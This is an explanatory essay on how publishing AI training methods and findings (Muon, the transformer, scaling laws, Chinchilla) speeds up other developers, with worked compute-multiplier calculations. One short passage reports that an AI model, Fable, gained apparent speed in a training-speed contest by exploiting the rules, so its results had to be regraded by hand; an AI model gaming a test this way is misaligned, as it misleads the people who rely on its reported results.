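# Publishing AI Training Methods and Research Findings as a Way of Advancing the Frontier

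## What does it mean to advance the AI frontier by publishing research?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) can advance the field by releasing a better model or by publishing how to make one. In 2017 researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, a type of neural network, and nearly every leading language model since then has used it, including those of Google's competitors. The paper's effect came almost entirely through the models that other people later built.

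Researchers use "frontier" for the most capable AI systems at a given time. Companies test models for months before they sell them and keep some for their own use, so the term can refer to a public frontier of released models or a private frontier that also includes unreleased ones.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers first collect text, clean it and remove duplicates. They then pretrain the network with a program that feeds it a passage, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers call the average error the loss, and perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale.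 A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it useful. Developers may train the model further on worked examples, reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or reward it when a program confirms that its mathematics is right or its code runs. They use this last method to make most reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before answering. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the Claude developer Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training.

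Post-training, the second stage, matters a good deal. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the finished products improved enormously. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) compares reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, the newer ones still improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models did overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. A paper about post-training can therefore be as useful to a competitor as one about pretraining.

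### Computation, data and algorithms

A better model depends on computation, data and algorithms. Researchers measure computation, or "compute", in arithmetic operations. The rule of thumb for pretraining a transformer is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Data means the choice and quality of the text as well as its amount. Algorithms are the architecture, the training objective, the settings and the order of the steps.

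A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same result with less computation, so researchers express algorithmic gains in units of computation. They define effective compute as

E = A × C

where C is the physical computation and A is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method doubles A, the developer can train as though it had twice as many chips. A method that does this has a compute multiplier of 2.

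In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 model evaluations to estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14 months. In February 2026, Anson Ho reported in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that published estimates of algorithmic progress ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, including post-training, was about tenfold a year, and he would not have been surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

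Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and A as defined here includes both. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* paired the published model recipe of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. It found that better data accounted for most of the progress, though it covered only pretraining at fairly small scale. If this holds for large models, a developer that publishes its architecture but not its data work has shared the smaller part of what it knows.

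The other complication is that A depends on C. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new method as a function f(C): the new method with computation C/f(C) matches the old one with computation C. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM, the design it replaced, to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Most of the other improvements tested gave less than a factor of two each, at any scale. In the paper's reconstruction, two ideas account for 88% of the progress up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the transformer, and a corrected rule for balancing model size against data. Both became public through papers. Ho is wary of the reconstruction because it extrapolates from runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations up to about 10²³.

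### What a developer can disclose

"Publishing" can mean anything from claiming a result to releasing a complete set of files. These forms of publishing can be ranked roughly by how much work each one saves a reader who wants the same capability.

1. The bare news that something works. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, noted that the model itself would stay inside the company for months. Competitors learned that the goal was within reach, and very little about how to get there.

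2. A result or a measurement. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Outsiders got a lot from them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, worked out that since early 2026 the loss had been falling about seven times faster than in the years before. They could not tell from the numbers what OpenAI had changed.

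3. The central idea. Some discoveries fit in a sentence. The corrected rule mentioned above, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022 and which people call Chinchilla scaling after their model, amounts to this: as computation grows, increase the data and the number of parameters in equal proportion. Earlier advice had favoured parameters. Ho and colleagues calculate that the change cut the computation for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

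4. The full recipe, with settings and failed attempts. A reader who knows the idea still has to find the learning rate, the data mixture and the order of steps that make it work, and each wrong guess costs a training run. Reports of failure save runs too. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described, in its paper on the reasoning model R1, two approaches that it had tried and dropped.

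5. Code and data. With these a reader can rerun the training instead of reconstructing it from a description. Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions, is an example, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts its makers among the few highly transparent developers.

6. The weights. Anyone who downloads the weights has the trained model and can skip training altogether. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model this way.

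Frameworks differ in how they rank the parts of a model release. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts 17 components into three classes of completeness, with the final weights in the lowest class and the full datasets and a detailed research paper in the highest. The ranking is based on whether outsiders can reproduce and check the work, and weights alone are not much use for that. The framework also separates a research paper from a technical report, which may describe how a model performs without enough detail to rebuild it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats datasets, code and weights separately instead of using a single scale, since a developer can release each more or less openly.

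White and colleagues write that developers usually release a model's architecture and final weights, and little else. Anyone who downloads such a model gets its present abilities, but to make a better one, they still need to know how it was trained.

### Three things "advancing the frontier" can mean

People who argue about whether a paper advanced the frontier often mean different things. Some mean that the best system anyone has, released or not, improved, which moves the private frontier. Others mean that the best system the public can use improved. Still others mean that rivals got closer to the leader, whether or not the leader improved.

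Researchers have measured the closing of the gap more than the other two, since measuring it requires only public models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has studied the computation needed to match an existing capability. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this fell roughly 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, against about threefold in the earlier work on pretraining. The two estimates show that a follower can move very fast, but not that following is that much easier than leading, because they cover different years and only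 the newer one includes post-training.

A paper can help rivals catch up without improving the best existing system. Suppose a leading lab has 100 units of computation and an algorithmic efficiency of 8, which gives it 800 units of effective compute. A rival with the same chips has an efficiency of 2, which gives it 200. The leader then publishes a method that doubles efficiency and that it has already used for a year. The rival's effective compute rises to 400, while the leader's stays at 800 because that figure already includes the gain. The leader's advantage shrinks from fourfold to twofold.

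If the leader keeps its strongest model private, the rival's improved model may become the best one on sale, which moves the public frontier. The private frontier moves only when someone gets ahead of where the leader was. That can happen when the paper comes from outside, such as from a university, and contains something the leader did not know. It can also happen when a rival combines the published method with a technique of its own, or when the leader, with competitors close behind, spends more and works faster. These effects are slower and much harder to trace to one paper.

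Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and a follower can often do it with only paid access to the stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that distillation can spread capabilities quickly but cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model that already exists. By contrast, a developer with more chips than the inventor of a published method can take that method further than the inventor did.

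### What would have happened without the paper

If a lab publishes a method and a competitor releases a much better model using it six months later, the paper may not account for the whole improvement. The competitor may already have been running the same experiments, hired someone who knew the method, or worked it out by studying the first lab's product. How much a paper sped up progress depends on what others would have known, and when, if it had not been published.

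How much a paper advances the frontier depends on how long another developer takes to get its method working after publication (the absorption delay) and how long that developer would have needed to find the method alone (the rediscovery time). If absorption takes three months and rediscovery would have taken two years, the paper matters a great deal. It changes little except who gets the credit if three other teams were weeks from the same result.

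Nobody can observe what would have happened if a paper had not been published, and the usual statistics do not solve this problem. Estimates of algorithmic progress typically fit a trend over time, and Ho admits that his own method assumed that all labs have equally good algorithms and data at any given date, which he calls clearly false. This assumption treats every discovery as available to all labs from the day someone makes it. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than estimated once this is corrected.

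The remaining evidence is indirect. It includes near-simultaneous discoveries, the timing of rivals' models, and what labs choose to hide. In late 2026, for example, Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that disclosure would speed up its rivals, and it knows its own secrets better than anyone outside. But it also has ordinary commercial reasons for keeping them, so its belief is weaker evidence than a measured effect would be.

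The same test applies when a lab releases a model and a paper together. The release alone shows competitors that such a model is possible and gives them outputs to study and train on, so the paper deserves credit only for what it adds. The importance of publishing research depends on two questions, one of which is how much a paper usually adds, and so how publishing a method compares with releasing a model as a way of advancing the frontier.

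The other concerns restraint. Most plans for slowing AI down limit models. Pachocki, for example, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and that they cross each one only once they have become better at understanding and monitoring what their systems do. A company could hold a model back under a promise like this and still publish the method behind it, which a competitor who has made no such promise could then use. Does restraint that covers only releases leave a gap large enough to matter?

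## How does a published method speed up other developers?

A published method can let other developers get more out of the chips they already have. It can also give them evidence that a goal is achievable, spare them experiments that would have failed, or serve as a starting point for their own methods. The savings in computation are the easiest of these effects to quantify.

### What a compute multiplier is worth in time

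A recent example is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers of language models had been using an optimiser called AdamW. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) released Muon with working code in *Muon*. By February 2025, researchers at Moonshot AI had tried it on bigger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon, after two changes, matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation, a compute multiplier of about 1.9.

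To express a multiplier as time, suppose that a developer's effective compute grows steadily from a starting level E₀:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(gt)

where t is time in years and g is the growth rate in natural logarithms per year. A method with multiplier m raises this to m × E₀ × e^(gt), which equals E₀ × e^(g(t + ln(m)/g)). The developer now has the effective compute that it would otherwise have reached ln(m)/g years later.

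Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, so g = ln(10) ≈ 2.30, and a lab publishes a method with m = 3. The jump is ln(3) / g ≈ 1.10 / 2.30 ≈ 0.48 years, or 5.7 months. Rivals need three months to get the method working and would have found it themselves six months after publication. They gain nothing for the first three months. For the next three, they are 5.7 months ahead of where they would have been. Then the gain disappears unless somebody has built on the method in the meantime, because the rivals would have had it anyway.

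The same formula gives these jumps for other multipliers and growth rates:

| Growth in effective compute | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 4.4 months | 7.6 months | 12.0 months |
| 10-fold a year | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 30-fold a year | 1.4 months | 2.4 months | 3.9 months |

The faster the field moves, the less time a given method saves. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, Muon's multiplier is equivalent to about 3.4 months of progress. Tenfold is a round figure close to Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress alone. Developers also keep buying chips, so the time saved is probably shorter.

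The formula overstates the gain for a reader who has already fixed the same inefficiency some other way, because it applies m to everything the reader has. The absorption delay also has a minimum length. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer who understood a rival's method on the day of release would still have to train a new model with it, which might take three months.

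### Proof that something can be done

In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than its competitors in CASP14, the field's biennial blind test. DeepMind did not publish the full method until July 2021. Until then, outsiders knew that the network predicted a three-dimensional structure directly from the sequences of related proteins and that it used attention, the main mechanism in transformers. They did not know the specific architecture, loss functions or training tricks.

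A small team of academics built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, and their paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's. According to Epoch AI, AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2% on the CASP14 proteins and RoseTTAFold 80.3%, on a score for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold used perhaps half as much training computation.

For this team, the AlphaFold 2 paper could supply only the last ten points. The demonstration and the outline had already given the team much of what it needed, although nobody can tell how far it would have got without them. This is also a favourable case, since teams that fail to copy a breakthrough rarely write it up.

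Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Once one lab has succeeded, others realise they can too and put people and chips on the problem. The news shortens the rediscovery time in the formula, so a later paper has less to add. If a lab publishes the method a year after showing the result, its rivals may already have worked it out. A paper published with the result reaches them while they still need the method.

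### Failed attempts that others need not repeat

Liu and colleagues also explained what had gone wrong. The original Muon did very well on small models, but its advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more text. They found that the weights and the outputs of the network's layers kept growing, until they left the range that the 16-bit number format could represent precisely. The cure was weight decay, a feature of AdamW that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

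W ← W − η(O + λW)

Here W is a matrix of weights, O is the change that Muon computes, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. The original Muon had no λW term. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of O is √(1/max(A, B)), so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones became unstable. Liu and colleagues also multiplied O by √max(A, B) to cancel this out.

"Muon is Scalable for LLM Training" compares three runs of an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to test weight decay: one with AdamW, one with the original Muon, and one with Muon plus weight decay. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of what a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens needs. Any large lab could have afforded to repeat the experiment. It would have been much more expensive to put Muon straight into a full-sized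 run because it won on a small model, then find out weeks later that the weights were drifting out of range.

The paper also saves readers some smaller experiments. Increasing the steps in Muon's inner calculation from five to ten made the calculation more accurate but did not improve the trained model. Tuning the momentum, which controls how much of each past change carries over into the next, gave no consistent gain. DeepSeek's account of the two approaches it dropped while making R1 helps in the same way.

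Reports like these reduce the computation a lab needs for experiments. This matters because Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computation for experiments rather than final training runs. The reports do not come close to eliminating that need, however. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can read everything their competitors publish, still use much more computation for experiments than for final runs.

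### A base for the next method

The training method Muon came out of a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as quickly as possible. Entrants start from the code behind the current record. Moonshot AI corrected the method for larger models, released its own code for running it across many chips, and used a variant to train Kimi K2. The maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, note that Zhipu AI used Muon to pretrain GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. DeepSeek lists it among the main innovations in its V4 model. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek adopted Muon after others had found and fixed its problems at scale.

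AI systems now also build on such public code. In a contest to train an image classifier on a standard dataset, Anthropic's model Fable cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable also gained some apparent speed by exploiting the rules, so people had to regrade its work by hand.

Follow-on work can make part of a temporary gain last. In the hypothetical case, the paper lets developers use the method in month three instead of month six. If every later discovery depends on that method, those discoveries also arrive three months early. The lasting gain is therefore at most three months, even though the temporary jump was 5.7 months. It is smaller if some of the growth in effective compute comes from buying chips, which a paper does not speed up. If algorithms account for half the growth, the lasting gain is about six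 weeks.

### When publication raises the best system in the world

The gains described so far go to developers who read the paper. Whether those gains also advance the private frontier depends first on how far those developers are behind the leader.

Call the leader's effective compute E_L and a rival's E_R, and suppose that the leader publishes a method it already uses. The rival rises to m × E_R and passes the leader only if

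m > E_L / E_R

Equivalently, the jump, ln(m)/g, must be longer than the rival's lag. At tenfold annual growth, a rival four months behind has a little under half the leader's effective compute, so it needs a multiplier above about 2.2. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models lag the best closed ones by four months on average, though their lag behind unreleased models must be longer. A rival a year behind needs a multiplier above ten. Most of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave multipliers below two, so the multiplier from a leader's paper will seldom be enough on its own to put a rival ahead of the leader.

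Publishing a method can advance the frontier when another developer is better able to exploit it than the publisher. Suppose a university team with 1 unit of effective compute finds a way to double it. The team then has 2 units, which is still far below the frontier. If the leading lab has 800 units and did not already have the method, reading the paper takes it to 1,600, doubling the effective compute behind the world's best system. Muon looks like an example, since its inventors compared it with other optimisers on a model of 124 million parameters. Whether the leading closed labs use it, or already had something equivalent, is not public.

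A publisher with plenty of chips can also be reluctant to develop its own method, as Google was after its 2017 paper on the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*. Google had designed its own AI chips and ran some of the largest data centres in the world. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told an audience at Stanford University that Google did not take the paper all that seriously, did not necessarily invest in scaling up the computation, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said that OpenAI "ran with it".

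A year after Google's transformer paper, OpenAI's *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018) introduced the first GPT model as "a combination of two existing ideas", transformers and pretraining on unlabelled text. OpenAI did not have to invent the architecture or pay for the research behind it.

It is unclear how much sooner this made GPT possible, because nobody knows how long another lab would have taken to rediscover the transformer. Translation systems already used attention before 2017, so another lab might have reached the same design fairly soon. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the 7.9-fold to 29-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues measured is worth two to three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. This comparison is rough because the transformer is itself part of the average. Brin also gives some of the credit to people, mentioning Ilya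 Sutskever, who went from Google to OpenAI. Sutskever left before the paper came out, so he cannot have brought the finished design with him. Still, if Google had kept the transformer to itself and gone on neglecting it, the best language models of the next few years would probably have been weaker.

Follow-on work can advance the frontier even if no rival overtakes the leader. In the earlier example, the leader has 800 units and a published method lifts a rival from 200 to 400. Suppose the rival, now working with better models, finds a further 1.5-fold improvement and publishes it. The rival then has 600 units, and the leader, after adopting the method, has 1,200. Epoch AI observes that large labs still follow the academic literature and can most easily copy smaller developers that release their models openly. The second paper advances the frontier only to the extent that the leader would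 have taken longer to find the method alone.

Closer rivals might also make the leader hurry. If a leader responded by spending more, so that its effective compute grew twelvefold in a year instead of tenfold, it would end the year about one month ahead of its old path. A sustained response would add up to a larger gain than many single methods provide. But Epoch AI mentions an argument, going back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, that companies have less reason to pay for inventing if others can copy an invention too cheaply. A leader whose rivals absorbed every method immediately might spend less on research, or stop publishing.

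### Do AI agents shorten the absorption delay?

To use a published method, a developer has to understand the paper, write the code, get it to work and train a model with it. AI agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code on its own, could speed up every step except the training run.

The best-known test of whether AI agents can reproduce published results is *CORE-Bench* (2024), which has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In the hardest version, agents receive a paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis to answer questions about the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

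Some of that improvement came from the software around the models. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the benchmark. It solved 51% of the tasks inside the agent program written by the benchmark's makers, and 95% inside OpenAI's own coding program. An earlier comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), used the benchmark's own program and found scores of only 27% for GPT-5 and 7% for DeepSeek-R1. Nadgir and colleagues also fixed errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, and the best agents still scored between 97% and 100%. In a small randomised experiment on 20 papers, people working with an agent took less than half as long to reproduce the results as people working alone. The true speed-up is probably larger, since a fifth of the solo attempts ran into the three-hour limit.

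Rerunning someone's code is the easy part of absorbing a method, though, and a developer who wants a rival's often has only the description. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) notes that its tasks come from a repository of projects that people had already got to run, so the benchmark also favours papers that are easy to reproduce.

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents could reproduce 100 machine-learning papers from 2025, grouped by what had been released with them. The best agent for each group reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, where it had to train the model first, and 15% of those without code, where it had to write the method from the text. The four models tested were not the strongest available, and each had one attempt per paper. The failures look fixable, because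 failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing budget and the most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In an earlier effort cited in *RECLAIM*, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, about 64%, without the original code.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, got much better results by making the agent list every claim it had to reproduce and not letting it finish until there was recorded evidence for each one. In twelve runs on four papers, without the original code, agents matched all 158 claims on their lists. But the agents wrote those lists and decided what counted as a match. Three of the papers date from 2016 and 2017 and describe famous methods, so the models' training data very likely included other people's versions of the code.

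These tests suggest that agents can already quickly absorb a method that comes with code, but that a method described only in prose still takes more work. A lab that publishes a paper without its code therefore holds back more than it may seem to, at least until agents get better at working from prose alone. None of the tests covers the problem Moonshot AI had with Muon, which worked on small models but got worse on larger ones. *RECLAIM*, for example, picks the experiment that needs the least compute to support each paper's main claim and caps it at 96 hours on a single high-end chip.

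Agents may also help a developer who knows what to look for rediscover a method much sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

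If agents cut the absorption delay in the hypothetical case from three months to one while rediscovery still takes six, the paper's head start grows from three months to five. If they also cut rediscovery to two months, the head start shrinks to one month.

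## What did publishing the scaling laws change?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. Developers can apply a published scaling law in their next training run without new chips and with hardly any new code. Researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind each published an influential study of these laws between 2017 and 2022, and the models that other companies trained afterwards give some idea of which of them followed the advice.

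### Planning a run before paying for it

A simple form of the law is

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss and C is the computation. The constant c is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Developers find a, b and c by experiment, and b is a small negative number. The part of the loss above c follows a power law: each doubling of computation removes the same percentage of it.

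Companies can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they cannot find good settings by trial and error at full size. Instead they train a series of much smaller models in the same way, fit a scaling curve to the results and extend it to their planned budget to estimate the large model's loss. They can also use the curve to monitor the full run, because a loss well above it suggests a fault.

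OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast GPT-4's final loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted the formula to smaller models, some trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very close to the actual loss.

### How much should go on size, and how much on data?

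In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained on 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on of each dataset, and looked for the best model size for each portion. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. For word-level language models the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by about 4.5%. Hestness and colleagues suggested that developers use such curves to project how much computation they would need to reach a target accuracy. The central idea of scaling laws was therefore public two years before OpenAI's better-known paper.

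They also found that a better architecture lowered the curve without making it steeper. This held for the designs they tried, including the LSTM, but not for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported experiments at OpenAI on transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found a power law for each thing that could hold a model back:

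- L ∝ N^−0.076 when the number of parameters N is the limit
- L ∝ D^−0.095 when the number of training tokens D is the limit
- L ∝ C^−0.050 when computation is the limit and the developer picks the best model size for it

Under the scaling law for computation, doubling the computation cuts the loss by only 3.4%. But the relation held across eight orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, so a company could rely on the gain.

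Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is the computation used in training, so a developer with ten times the computation should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. But they also noticed that to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text, data had to grow roughly as C^0.54, twice the exponent in their advice. They took this to mean that the laws would break down at some much larger scale.

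Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected the advice two years later. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. They varied the length of training for models of fixed size. They then fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model, which gave a valley-shaped curve for each budget with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

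L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can remove, the next term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little data. The first two methods gave exponents of almost exactly 0.50 for both size and data, and the formula gave 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. Model size and training data should therefore grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter.

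Later researchers checked the correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling*, found errors in the fitted formula, and their repaired version agreed better with the other two methods. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result and traced the disagreement to three details: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the optimiser at different scales. Fixing these gave them DeepMind's answer.

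DeepMind also tested the advice at full size. It had trained its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser and a slightly different way of splitting text into tokens, so the change in model size and training data may not account for the whole gain.

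### Spending GPT-3's budget again

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took

C = 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 120N². Solving for N gives

N = √(C / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰

The best use of GPT-3's training compute was therefore to train a model with about 51 billion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens of text. The table repeats this calculation for other large models of the time. The sizes and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except for PaLM's, which come from Ho and colleagues.

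| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations (× 10²³) | Better split of the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | 51 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 | 52 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 | 65 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
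| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 25 | 145 billion parameters, 2.9 trillion tokens |

Any reader of the 2022 paper could calculate that GPT-3's budget was enough to train a better model. The new model would need more than three times as much text, but it would have less than a third as many parameters and so cost less than a third as much to run for each word. Hoffmann and colleagues also calculated that a model of GPT-3's size made sense only for a developer with about 3.85 × 10²⁴ operations available for training, 12 times as many as OpenAI had used.

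### Did the OpenAI paper speed anyone up?

After January 2020, other developers built models as Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended. Four of the five models in the table were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size, which Hoffmann and colleagues attribute to the Kaplan paper and to GPT-3's set-up. The table can't separate the two influences, because a developer who copied GPT-3 would also have used about 300 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that the scaling rule behind many models is unknown.

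Developers who did follow the paper copied its mistake. Ho and colleagues calculate that the old split used 1.75 times as much computation as needed for a model on the scale of GPT-2, and four times as much on the scale of PaLM. Baidu's results would have been a better guide. Hestness and colleagues found that the size of the best language model grew roughly as the 0.69 power of the data, which converts to a split of about C^0.41 for size and C^0.59 for data. This is much closer to DeepMind's even split than OpenAI's 0.73 and 0.27 were. The conversion is rough because Baidu's researchers studied which model best fits a given set of text, not how to divide a fixed amount of computation.

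Other companies' computing budgets did not jump either. PaLM, which Google published in April 2022, used about eight times as much computation as GPT-3 had almost two years earlier. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the budgets of notable models were growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, they would have risen 15-fold over the same period. GPT-3 was itself a big leap, so some slowing was expected, but PaLM's size does not suggest a sudden rise in budgets across the field. Many researchers were unimpressed even by GPT-3. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written two years later, describes the GPT-3 paper as coming out "to no fanfare and much scoffing".

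The people who believed most strongly in scaling were convinced before the paper came out. Dario Amodei, one of its authors, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017. In an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm, he said that GPT-2 convinced him in 2019. Before OpenAI he had worked in Baidu's speech group, and Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper, with Amodei as first author, as earlier evidence of a power law. The idea also reached DeepMind through a former OpenAI employee. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Geoffrey Irving left for DeepMind in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models.

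The rediscovery time also looks short. Kaplan and colleagues mention in a footnote that another group's paper, with similar predictions about how loss depends on model size and data, appeared just after they had finished. Together with Baidu's study, this suggests that outsiders would have had a scaling law in 2020 even if OpenAI had not published one. They would not have had OpenAI's wide range of measurements on transformers or its incorrect advice on how to use them. The paper probably made some researchers more confident, but there is little sign that it led to better models much sooner.

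### The DeepMind paper had more effect

There is a stronger case that DeepMind's correction sped up the field. If computing budgets grew 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, then effective compute grew about 11.6-fold a year. At that rate, by the ln(m)/g formula, a multiplier of two to four was worth three to seven months to any developer still using the old split.

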